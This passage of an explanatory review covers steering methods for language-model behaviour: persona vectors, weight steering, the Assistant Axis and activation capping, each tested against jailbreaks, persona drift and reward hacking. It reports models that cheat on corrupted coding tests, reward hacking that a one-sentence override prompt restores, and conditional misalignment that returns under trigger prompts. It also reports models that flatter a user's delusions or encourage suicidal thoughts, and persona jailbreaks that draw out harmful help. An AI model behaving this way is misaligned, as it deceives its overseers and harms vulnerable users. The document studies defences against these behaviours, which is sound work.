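| Insecure code | 4.0 → 0.1 | 51.6 → 51.3 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 → 1.0 | 22.7 → 3.9 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 → 0.2 | 51.7 → 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 → 1.8 | 16.8 → 6.2 |

On general questions, the method removed 96.6% of the misalignment on average, and fewer answers were incoherent. A 32-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. On three of the four datasets, however, the vector also kept models from learning much of the specific behavior in the training data. This is harmless when that behavior is giving bad legal advice, but it means the method does not fully separate learning a narrow behavior from a broad change of character.

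Results on harmless tasks were mixed. The vector did not hinder supervised fine-tuning on algebra with redefined operators, and accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%. However, the vector badly harmed reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a three-billion-parameter model's score on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%, but with the evil vector added, the model finished at 66.0% when λ = 1 and 38.3% when λ = 5. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so a vector that makes those attempts worse may leave few good ones to reward.

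Kaczér and colleagues preferred to mix about 5% ordinary assistant examples into the training data, choosing examples to which misaligned models assign much lower probability than an aligned model does. This removed 94.3% of the general misalignment without impeding learning, but it produced incoherent answers more often than the persona vector did.

The original researchers checked how preventative steering affects capability, but not whether it changes how likely a model is to refuse harmful requests. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Fine-tuning on their data raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. The attack success rate below is the share of harmful requests from the HarmBench collection that the model complied with.

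| Model | Trait | Trait expression at λ = 3 | Attack success, λ = 0 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

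The hallucination vector changed refusals much more than it changed hallucination. This happened to make the models safer, possibly in part because the vector counteracted the hallucination data, which had itself reduced refusals. The changes were smaller for sycophancy, and safety benchmarks gave conflicting results on whether they made the models more or less safe. MMLU moved by at most 2.1 percentage points as λ varied, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly, so neither score would have revealed these changes in refusals and safety.

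The traits were also harder to suppress than in the earlier experiments, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues also steered models at inference time and reduced trait expression to below 6%. Those scores cannot be compared with the ones in the table because they come from the original models, which had never learned the traits.

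### Building the change into the weights

Preventative steering changes the weights indirectly. Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in 2025, changes them directly. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to display a behaviour and another to display the opposite, then computes

new weights = original weights + λ × (weights of the first copy − weights of the second copy).

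This method applies the subtraction used to compute a steering vector to the model's parameters instead of its activations. The resulting model needs no intervention while it runs.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, compared the approach with activation steering as a way to make models refuse harmful requests. They limited weight steering to one type of component, the output weights of each layer's feed-forward network. Their own method, C-ΔΘ, restricts it further, to the under 5% of parameters that seem to matter most for refusal. These are the refusal rates for requests about crime:

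| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, harmful / harmless requests | Gemma-3-4B, harmful / harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.2% / 1.2% | 34.8% / 0.4% |
| Activation steering | 84.6% / 25.0% | 90.2% / 68.0% |
| Contrastive weight steering | 86.0% / 15.4% | 83.0% / 3.0% |
| C-ΔΘ | 83.6% / 2.6% | 90.8% / 2.8% |

The weight edits caused far fewer false refusals than activation steering at similar rates of refusing harmful requests, but they were weaker where the line between harmful and harmless is blurred. On health requests, Gemma-3-12B refused only 14.2% of the time with C-ΔΘ and 15.8% with plain weight steering, compared with at least 39.4% in every activation steering setting.

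The edits also worked on unfamiliar prompts. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, C-ΔΘ raised Llama's refusal rate from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, depending on the category of harm the edit targeted. But Kasliwal and colleagues compared these results only with the original model, so it is unclear whether weight edits generalise further than activation steering. The edits also affected behaviour beyond their targets. An edit trained on crime raised refusals of harmful health requests from 50% to 90%, and one trained on sexual content lowered Llama's score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 65.4%.

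### Objections to persona vectors

A developer has to name a trait before extracting its vector, so the method does not directly protect against faults that nobody has thought of. But one broad vector can cover several domains. The evil vector worked on code, legal, medical and security data, and Kaczér and colleagues extracted it in less than an hour on one graphics processor. Screening training data helps less with unforeseen faults, because it too covers only traits that someone has already described.

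The judge is another weak point, because the same kind of model often selects the responses that define the vector and then grades the steered output. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that their judge agreed closely with human raters, and their results held up with a different judge. This is good evidence that the judge applies its rubric sensibly, but the rubric may still miss some of what people mean by sycophancy.

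Model size is harder to answer. The later tests reach 14 and 32 billion parameters, and by late 2026 these are still small models.

Preventative steering also risks hiding a trait. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied a similar method, inoculation prompting, in which a prompt asks for or permits the bad behaviour during training and is left out afterwards. Without the prompt, the models passed standard tests, but the misalignment returned when they were given the training prompt or harmless prompts of a similar form, even some with the opposite meaning. The study did not test preventative steering, but the same weakness is conceivable, because in the worked example a later prompt that raised the projection by 3 would return the model to the state in which it learned from the bad data.

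### Humour, role-play and variety

These studies scored traits, coherence, refusals and correct answers. None measured the diversity or creative quality of the text. Even the humour experiments scored only whether each response was playful.

The nearest evidence comes from *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026), which tested 36 vectors on summarising and email writing. The vectors were extracted with prompts designed to bring out a style. Expression of the traits dropped significantly on both tasks. Combining up to four vectors weakened the traits further and made the text less coherent, regardless of the method used to combine them. Adding three vectors might therefore not produce a voice that is dry, warm and slightly formal.

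Screening training data with persona vectors might also narrow a model's range of outputs. Anthropic found that some requests for romantic or sexual role-play activate the sycophancy vector, so removing every sample with a high sycophancy estimate would remove some role-play and leave the model with fewer examples of speaking in another voice. Similarly, preventative steering with an evil vector to keep a model from learning to give harmful advice might also make it harder for the model to learn to write a convincing villain from a novelist's drafts.

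## The Assistant Axis: locating a model's default character

A persona vector isolates one trait, which researchers must name in advance. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) instead compares a model's activations while it plays hundreds of characters with its activations when it answers as itself. The Assistant Axis is the direction that separates the two. The paper appeared in January 2026 and became a spotlight paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It also introduced activation capping, which uses the axis to decide when to intervene and therefore depends on how well a model's position on the axis indicates its behaviour.

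### From 275 roles to role vectors

The experiments used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With the help of another language model, Lu and colleagues listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Each model answered every question under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. To capture the default character, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, using four neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself" and one run with no system prompt.

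An LLM judge sorted the role responses into three groups. In full role-play, the model never mentions being an AI. In partial role-play, it still identifies as an AI but shows some attributes of the role. The remaining responses show no role-play, and the researchers discarded them. For each role, they took the full and partial groups that had at least ten responses and averaged the activations over all response tokens in each group to get a role vector. A role can therefore have two vectors, so the 275 roles yielded between 377 and 463, depending on the model.

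### The main differences between characters

Lu and colleagues then applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much a set of vectors varies along them. The first component is the direction of greatest variation, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at a right angle to all the earlier ones.

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance | Roles at one end of the first component | Roles at the other end |
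|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Engineer, analyst | Bohemian, bard |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Evaluator, consultant | Bohemian, trickster |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Evaluator, consultant | Ghost, bard |

Activations in these models have thousands of entries, but a few components describe much of how the characters differ. These components explain less of the variation in ordinary conversation, accounting for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations on 18,777 responses from a chat dataset. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the text.

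The first component was very similar across the models. Roles' positions along it correlated above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components differed more. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective beings such as a swarm to individuals such as a teenager, while in Gemma it ran from informal roles to systematic ones.

The default assistant falls near the same end of the first component as the consultants and evaluators. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, it is 0.03 from that end. On each of the next nine components, it is at least 0.27 from either end. The researchers therefore interpret the first component as a measure of how much a character resembles the assistant.

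The components came from the role vectors alone, so the method did not force the default assistant to an extreme. Responses with partial role-play may still have made the first component more prominent, since they mix the assistant with another character by definition. The pattern also did not hold in the older Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not clearly pick out assistant-like roles and the default assistant did not fall at either end.

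### Defining the axis

Because of such exceptions, Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the full role-play vectors.

This is the difference-of-means method again, with hundreds of characters taking the place of the negative examples. Each layer has its own axis.

Suppose activations had only two entries, with the default assistant at (6, 2) and just three roles: consultant at (4, 2), angel at (1, 4) and demon at (1, 0). The roles average (2, 2), and subtracting this from the assistant gives an axis of (4, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length one. The assistant's projection onto the axis is 6, the consultant's is 4, and the angel's and demon's are both 1. The angel and demon differ only in their second entry, which doesn't affect the projection.

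In the real models, the cosine similarity between the axis and the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. A cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in such a large space would be almost at right angles, so the match is strong, though the directions are clearly not the same. The researchers also compared 240 character traits with Qwen's axis. Transparent, grounded and flexible were toward the assistant end, and enigmatic, subversive and dramatic were toward the other.

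Part of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues ran the base version of Gemma on responses that the finished version had written, the two versions' role vectors were nearly identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. The base model processed these responses but did not write them, so the result shows that it already distinguishes the characters, but not that it has a default character. Anthropic reports that in pre-trained models the axis is already associated with human roles such as therapists, consultants and coaches.

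The axis can be reproduced in English, but it differs across languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt Qwen's axis from only 30 roles and 50 questions, and the result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. When they translated the prompts into 30 other languages, similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation explains little of the gap. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes further from the English one, though Chinese scored only 0.621 despite its abundance of text.

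A language model did the translation and no native speaker checked it, so poor translation may explain some of the differences. Even so, the published axis describes a model's default character in English and may not describe it well in Swahili.

### Steering away from the assistant

Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis influences behaviour by adding vectors along it at a middle layer, at every token. They chose 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger, which unsteered models usually adopt while still describing themselves as an AI. Each model received four prompts per role and five questions about itself, such as "What is your name?"

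Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on their assigned role completely. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, the unsteered Qwen named the Chinese laboratory that developed it, while the steered version gave São Paulo as its birthplace. As a debugger, the steered Qwen became Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Of the three models, Qwen was the most likely to invent a human identity. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones equally often.

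At higher steering strengths, Llama and Gemma wrote in mystical, theatrical prose. Gemma, playing a judge, introduced itself with "I am the gavel, the scale of justice held aloft". Qwen also became mystical at extreme settings, though it often kept inventing human lives. According to Anthropic, this style appeared regardless of the prompt, which suggests that the far end of the axis is a kind of average character rather than the absence of one.

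Lu and colleagues print five excerpts from Llama steered away from the assistant. Four of them contain both "tapestry" and "symphony", although the roles are as different as researcher, planner, moderator and engineer. The experiment did not measure diversity, and five selected excerpts cannot establish how diverse the outputs were. The excerpts do suggest that text can become much more ornate while responses to different requests become more alike.

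Role-play also appears to add to the assistant character rather than replace it. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 3 4B as it answered normally, played one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) or wrote a story. One feature that makes the model validate a user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for each character. In stories, features for the assistant's traits and identity were almost always inactive, except for one at an early layer.

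Yet Danilov and colleagues found that amplifying some features that were active mainly in stories also moved the model's internal state away from the assistant. They measured this along their own direction, built much like the Assistant Axis. A low projection may therefore fail to distinguish a model that has adopted another identity from one that is using the same mechanisms to write fiction.

### Steering toward the assistant

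Lu and colleagues tested steering in the other direction on persona-based jailbreaks, which use a role to obtain harmful answers. They sampled 1,100 prompts covering 44 categories of harm. Without steering, the jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Similar questions without a jailbreak produced harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. An LLM judge scored the responses and agreed with a human rater on 91.6% of a sample of 200 responses.

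Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the models usually still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. For example, Llama, playing an eco-extremist, had suggested vandalism and cyber attacks against polluting businesses. With steering, it suggested boycotts and reporting violations to regulators.

Some harmless answers also failed to address the question. When asked how to evade detection while exploring unsecured systems, steered Qwen recommended strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. That is a good outcome for this request, but it suggests that part of the safety gain comes from generic text that no longer responds closely to the question. A harmfulness score cannot distinguish such text from a thoughtful redirection.

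Yoo and colleagues ran an independent check using one persona-based jailbreak and 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Steering Qwen toward the assistant at λ = 0.75 lowered the share of responses that clearly gave harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. They scaled λ to the typical size of activations in each language, so the value cannot be compared with those in other studies.

At low strength, an axis from the same language as the request reduced harmful help by 1.8 percentage points more than the English one, but at higher strengths the two reduced it by similar amounts. As with persona vectors from early in training, quite different directions can produce similar changes in behaviour.

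### Persona drift in conversation

Researchers can also use the axis only for measurement, by projecting activations onto it without changing them. Lu and colleagues had another language model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. For each kind, they wrote five user profiles with 20 topics each, which gave 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three different models as the user. The tested models received no system prompt, and so no instruction to play a character.

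Coding conversations kept all three models within their usual assistant range, and writing conversations mostly did too, although Gemma drifted on some writing tasks. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved the models well away from the assistant. Philosophy had the strongest effect on Llama. The general pattern held for every combination of model and simulated user.

To find out what moves a model along the axis, the researchers computed sentence embeddings of 15,000 user messages and used them to predict the projection of the model's next response onto the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the projection, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous response. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations and practical advice kept the projection high. It fell when users disclosed emotional distress, pressed the model to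 reflect on its own nature, or asked for a particular authorial voice.

"Drift" may therefore be a misleading word for much of this change. It suggests something that builds up gradually inside the model, but the latest message better predicted the model's position on the axis. The average position can fall steadily just because users ask more searching questions as a conversation goes on. Lu and colleagues point out that the latest message depends on the earlier conversation, so the regression cannot fully separate the two explanations.

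In one case study, Qwen moved back toward the assistant character during a conversation. A jailbreak had cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its projection onto the Assistant Axis started out low. As the user asked for ordinary explanations about investing, the projection returned to the assistant range. Qwen had answered every earlier unethical question, but it now refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated trials.

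Danilov and colleagues found that one feature linked to immersion in a character was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant samples, but in as many as 23% when the user expressed stress and 16.2% when the user expressed anger. In these cases the assistant sometimes adopted a theatrical tone or added stage directions. Their follow-up conversations suggest that Gemma enters this state immediately, while Llama moves into it over several turns.

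In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) further qualify the finding that coding keeps a model in character. They copied a real coding session of 1,242 user turns at 12 points, and at each point asked 23 models unrelated questions about themselves, such as which programming language they preferred. They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length. On a scale from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like), 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler.

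These results can be reconciled with the stable projections in coding conversations, because Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was answering questions about code, whereas Ding and colleagues judged replies to personal questions. The final question was the same after the real session and after the filler, so the difference must come from the earlier context, and the latest message is not the whole explanation.

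The change often appeared by the earliest point Ding and colleagues measured, and other real coding sessions produced similar shifts, so it did not depend on a long build-up or on one particular history. Much of the change was also mild. Naming Python as a favourite language, for example, departs from the model's usual caution about preferences but is not dangerous.

Lu and colleagues used simulated users in all their conversations. None of the models they tested was a frontier model, even in January 2026, and none was trained in extended reasoning. Their figures are good evidence that the effect exists across several model families, but they do not measure how often it happens to real users of current systems.

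### Is distance from the assistant dangerous?

Some drifting models behaved badly. In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced they had awakened an AI mind and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen, by then far from the assistant end, replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." In another, Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Harm occurred alongside distance from the assistant end in these cases, but a few conversations are not enough to establish how closely the two are linked.

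Lu and colleagues examined this more systematically by giving a model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asking a harmful question in the second turn. They paired each of 2,750 opening turns with 440 harmful questions. The further the model's first response was from the assistant, the more often its second response was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across the three models.

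Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with distance accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation. The role itself probably explains some of the rest, since angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while distant characters only sometimes did. A low projection is therefore weak evidence of danger, though a high one is reassuring, at least for requests like these.

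The correlation also cannot establish that distance causes harm, because the role prompt stays in the conversation and can influence the second answer directly. Steering is a better test of cause. If distance alone made models harmful, steering them away from the assistant should greatly increase harmful answers. Lu and colleagues saw only a slight rise on jailbreak prompts, but success rates on those prompts were already high, which left limited room for an increase. Yoo and colleagues started from a much lower success rate of 51.1%, and steering away at λ = −0.5 raised it only to 57.7%.

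Lu and colleagues cautiously conclude that leaving the assistant persona opens up the possibility of harmful traits. This fits the evidence better than treating distance as a measure of danger. In the two-entry example, the angel and the demon both have a projection of 1, and they differ only in the entry at a right angle to the axis. A rule that uses only the Assistant Axis therefore cannot distinguish them, though measuring a second direction, such as a persona vector for evil, might.

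## Activation capping: the rule, its calibration and its results

Steering toward the Assistant end of the Assistant Axis reduces harmful answers, but it shifts every activation, even when the model is already acting as the Assistant. Anthropic warns that this could harm a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection onto the axis falls below a threshold, τ. In their tests, capping removed more than half of the harmful responses to jailbreak prompts with no clear loss on four benchmarks. There is much less evidence that it prevents harm in long, emotional conversations.

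### The rule

At each chosen layer, and for every token, the software replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, scaled to length one. The difference ⟨h,v⟩ − τ is positive if the projection lies above the threshold and negative if it lies below. The "min" takes the smaller of this difference and zero. Above the threshold it equals zero, so h stays the same. Below the threshold it equals the shortfall, written as a negative number, and subtracting that multiple of v raises the projection to exactly τ.

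The table compares a cap at τ = 5 with ordinary steering that adds 3v.

| Original projection | min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0) | Projection after capping | Projection after adding 3v |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | −3 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 10 |

Adding 3v happens to be right for the middle row. It moves the top activation too little and the bottom one for no reason.

Despite its name, the cap sets only a minimum on the projection here, because higher projections are more assistant-like. Lu and colleagues note that replacing "min" with "max" would set a maximum instead, which would suit a direction for an unwanted trait.

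The rule does not change the part of the activation perpendicular to v. In the earlier two-entry example, the axis was (1, 0), the angel was at (1, 4) and the demon was at (1, 0). A cap at τ = 5 moves them to (5, 4) and (5, 0). Both projections are now acceptable, and the angel and demon still differ as much as before. A capped model can therefore keep some features of a role while its position on the Assistant Axis changes.

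### Conditional activation steering

An earlier method, conditional activation steering (CAST), also intervenes only some of the time. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, started from the problem that adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. They added a second vector, c, which represents a type of prompt, and used it as a switch:

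new activation = h + f × λ × v,

where f is 1 if the cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. At some layers the switch works the other way round and turns on below the threshold.

To build a condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories, and paired each with a random ordinary instruction. They centred the activations and took their first principal component. An automated search then chose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. Operators can also combine conditions, for example to refuse requests for either adult content or social stereotypes. They can reverse a condition too, for example to refuse everything except legal questions.

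In one example, the refusal vector alone made a small Qwen model refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition vector added, the model answered that question, though it wrongly listed the European Union as a country. It still refused to write a story that romanticised suicide.

Once a prompt meets its condition, CAST adds the same vector for the rest of the response, however far the prompt exceeded the threshold. Capping checks every token at every capped layer, and the size of the correction depends on how far the activation falls below the threshold. An advantage of CAST is that it can detect one thing and change another, such as detecting hate speech and increasing refusal. Capping uses a single direction for both jobs, so if the Assistant Axis misrepresents what a model is doing, the cap acts at the wrong time and also pushes in the wrong direction.

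### Calibrating the threshold

To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 responses from their earlier experiments, in which the models either acted as the default assistant or took on other identities. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of these projections as thresholds. The 25th gave the best trade-off between reducing harm and preserving abilities. It was also close to the default assistant's average projection, so they describe the cap as holding the model's projection at roughly its typical value.

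This is puzzling if percentiles count up from the lowest projection, as they normally do. Lu and colleagues confirm in their code's documentation that higher projections are more assistant-like. In a collection with so much role-play, the default assistant should be near the top, not a quarter of the way up.

Lu and colleagues probably count the percentiles from the assistant end. In an appendix, they call the 1st percentile a stricter cap than the 25th. If they counted from the bottom, a minimum at the 1st percentile would be the loosest of the four, since it would change only one response in a hundred. The documentation also describes capping as stopping activations from "exceeding a threshold", which would make sense if the software reverses the axis and sets a maximum. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's average default state was above the English threshold in English but below it in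 all 30 other languages they tested. That would be surprising if the threshold were deep in the role-play range.

The difference affects how often the cap acts. Suppose 100 responses have projections of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The 25th percentile is about 25 if we count from the bottom, and a cap there changes a quarter of the responses. If we count from the assistant end, it is about 75, and the cap changes three-quarters of them.

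If τ is near the default assistant's average, the cap also affects ordinary conversation. About half of the assistant's activations would fall below τ if they were spread evenly around that average. Most of the corrections would be small, but they would be more frequent than Anthropic implies by saying that capping acts only when activations drift beyond a normal range.

A percentile also depends on which responses are in the collection. Adding more responses written as ghosts or bards would lower the threshold, even though the model had not changed. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes a calibration that depends less on the mix of responses. This method uses a cap to keep activations close to a direction for coherent English. The threshold lies midway between the tails of two distributions, one recorded while the model described a concept in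 coherent English and the other while it acted the concept out. The paper measures closeness by cosine similarity instead of projection, so the length of an activation does not affect the measurement.

### Choosing the layers

Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect. One plausible reason is that each later layer adds to the residual stream and can lower the projection again. The researchers tested bands of 4, 8 and 16 neighbouring layers in Qwen 3 32B, and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama 3.3 70B, centred at various depths.

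| Model | Total layers | Best band | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | 64 | 46 to 53 | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 56 to 71 | 20% |

Both bands come later than the middle layers the researchers used for ordinary steering. They published no capping settings for Gemma 2 27B, the third model in their study, so the results below cover only Qwen and Llama.

Capping along the first principal component of the role vectors, which points in a similar direction to the Assistant Axis, reduced harmful responses less than capping along the axis itself in both models. Two directions that produce similar behaviour when added to a model's activations can therefore perform differently when used for capping, possibly because capping also depends on the direction ranking activations correctly.

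### Jailbreaks and benchmarks

Like the steering test, the safety test used 1,100 persona-based jailbreak prompts. Lu and colleagues report that capping with the best settings reduced the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60%. Anthropic's summary of the same work gives the reduction as roughly 50%.

Either reduction is large, but many jailbreaks still worked. A 60% reduction from the success rates without steering leaves 26% to 35%, and a 50% reduction leaves 33% to 44%. Both ranges are far above the rate for similar questions asked without a jailbreak, so capping did not restore the models' ordinary level of safety.

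To look for lost abilities, the researchers used four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | School mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

They included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's "soft skills". They found no overall loss of performance at the chosen settings, and some other settings slightly improved individual scores.

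These tests can rule out serious damage but not a small loss. A score of 80% on 541 problems has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and EQ-Bench is much shorter. In a related experiment, switching to a faster software library was enough to lower scores by 2% to 3%. The researchers also chose the layers and threshold using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to report the results, which probably made the results look slightly better. This could not have produced a 60% fall in harmful responses, but it could hide a benchmark loss of a point or two.

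None of the four benchmarks asks for a story, a character or a distinctive voice. They cannot show whether capping affects creative writing.

### Comparison with constant steering

Lu and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of capped and unmodified models. Testing whether capping is better than ordinary steering requires comparing the two methods on the same tasks, using the same direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a different behaviour.

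Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended job. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, a model that reasons at length before it acts, programming tasks with deliberately corrupted tests. An honest solution would fail those tests, but the model could pass them by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into its code. The researchers computed a direction from passages in which the model cheated and passages in which it declined to, then intervened at layer 35 on every reasoning token. Because this direction points toward cheating, the cap set a maximum on the activation along it.

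| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted an honest attempt | Solved the uncorrupted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Cap at τ = 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| Cap at τ = −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at τ = −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Constant steering, λ = −2 | 3% | 80% | 72% |
| Constant steering, λ = −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Written rules against cheating in the prompt | 2% | 78% | 77% |

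Capping clearly worked on a reasoning model, but constant steering did about as well. Each percentage comes from 60 runs, and the 90% confidence intervals for the solve rates extend about nine points in either direction, so the differences in the last column mean little. The best result in the study came from adding a vector trained by gradient descent. At one strength, this vector eliminated cheating, and the model solved 82% of the uncorrupted tasks.

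Meek and colleagues still see three reasons to prefer a cap. It changes activations by less on average, leaves many tokens' activations unchanged, and makes the range of possible activations easier to predict. These reasons concern the risk of unforeseen side effects, which a coding benchmark may not detect. The researchers also acknowledge that reducing variation along a direction might harm performance over many generations, although they did not observe this.

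Minimum thresholds, which they call floors, did less well in their study. They built a direction from passages in which the model cited the written rules against cheating, then kept the projection onto it from falling below a set value. The floor reduced cheating only to between 10% and 22%, whereas adding the same vector reduced it to 3%. The Assistant Axis cap is also a floor, but it uses a different direction at many layers, so this result does not predict how well the cap works. The result does suggest that a method that reliably removes an unwanted property may be less reliable at adding a missing one.

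The thresholds also did not work for other kinds of text. When Meek and colleagues moved from programming to ordinary questions, the projections had a different distribution, so they had to set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new thresholds. With a trained vector, the strictest cap they reported reduced cheating from 42% to 18%, and the strongest constant steering reduced it to 6%. Broken or nonsensical answers rose from 4% to 8% with the cap and to 11% with constant steering. The cap's smaller effects on both measures are what one would expect from a weaker intervention of either kind.

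Prompting worked as well as capping on the programming tasks, but most of its benefit disappeared when the user added one sentence telling the model to disregard any rule that stopped it from passing the tests. Capping is plausibly more robust, but the researchers did not try that sentence on a capped model.

Work on honesty also supports selective steering. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* tests two methods that steer only the tokens on the dishonest side of a boundary. They restored honesty about as well as constant steering did, while largely avoiding its damage to the model's abilities. The honesty rate rose from 53.6% to 81.2% when instructions pushed the model to be dishonest, and from 46.2% to 79.4% in models that had become dishonest through fine-tuning on narrow bad data. Constant steering evidently does more damage in some settings than in others, and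 a cap is more useful where the damage is large.

### The replayed conversations

Besides jailbreaks, which are deliberate attacks, Lu and colleagues were also concerned about ordinary conversations in which a model gradually leaves its assistant character and harms a user who never asked for that. They tested capping on several such conversations by resending the user messages verbatim to a capped model.

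One was the conversation in which Qwen encouraged a user who believed they had awakened an AI mind. The original model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user toward healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues objected to the original replies because the model seemed to be flattering the user's beliefs instead of examining them. They did not want the capped model simply to deny that an AI could have experiences.

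In another conversation, a user told Qwen about a traumatic experience they were afraid to share with anyone else. As the user withdrew from other people, Qwen presented itself as a permanent companion and supported their wish to isolate themselves. It also missed a possible reference to suicide. With capping, it remained supportive but encouraged contact with other people.

The most serious case involved Llama and a distressed user who had become attached to it. The original model claimed a special relationship with the user and eventually endorsed their wish to leave the world behind. The capped model still responded warmly, but it suggested that the user also seek out other people and recognised the suicidal statements as signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues judge the original replies clearly inappropriate, but do not claim that the capped replies were the best way to respond to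 someone at risk.

The researchers also replayed the jailbreak that cast Qwen as a broker of inside information. The capped model still accepted the role, but it refused the unethical requests or redirected them to legal alternatives. Its projection did not fall sharply at the start, as it had in the original conversation. The researchers measured projections at the middle layer, which runs before any of the capped layers, so the cap could not have raised those values directly. The values probably stayed high because the capped model wrote different text, which then became part of its input.

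The same feedback makes the longer replays harder to interpret. By the tenth turn, a capped model's reply could be better because its activations are capped, because the earlier replies in the conversation were better, or both. The user's messages were also written in response to the original model. A user given more careful answers early on might have calmed down, or might have become frustrated and pushed harder. Lu and colleagues report that reusing the messages did not seriously disrupt the flow of the conversation, but these replays cannot show how a user would respond to a capped model.

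Some of the improvement may also be due to chance. The researchers chose these conversations because the model had behaved badly in them, and language models' responses vary from one run to the next, so a second run without capping might have shown some improvement too. The researchers also used the conversations to help confirm their choice of layers and threshold, so the results are not an independent test of those settings.

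The replays are best read as demonstrations that capping can change the course of a harmful conversation. They do not measure how often it would, and the researchers' figure of nearly 60% comes only from jailbreaks. The researchers could have measured a rate by using a cap to rerun their hundreds of simulated therapy and philosophy conversations, in which drift was common.

### Reasoning models, commercial models and a single direction

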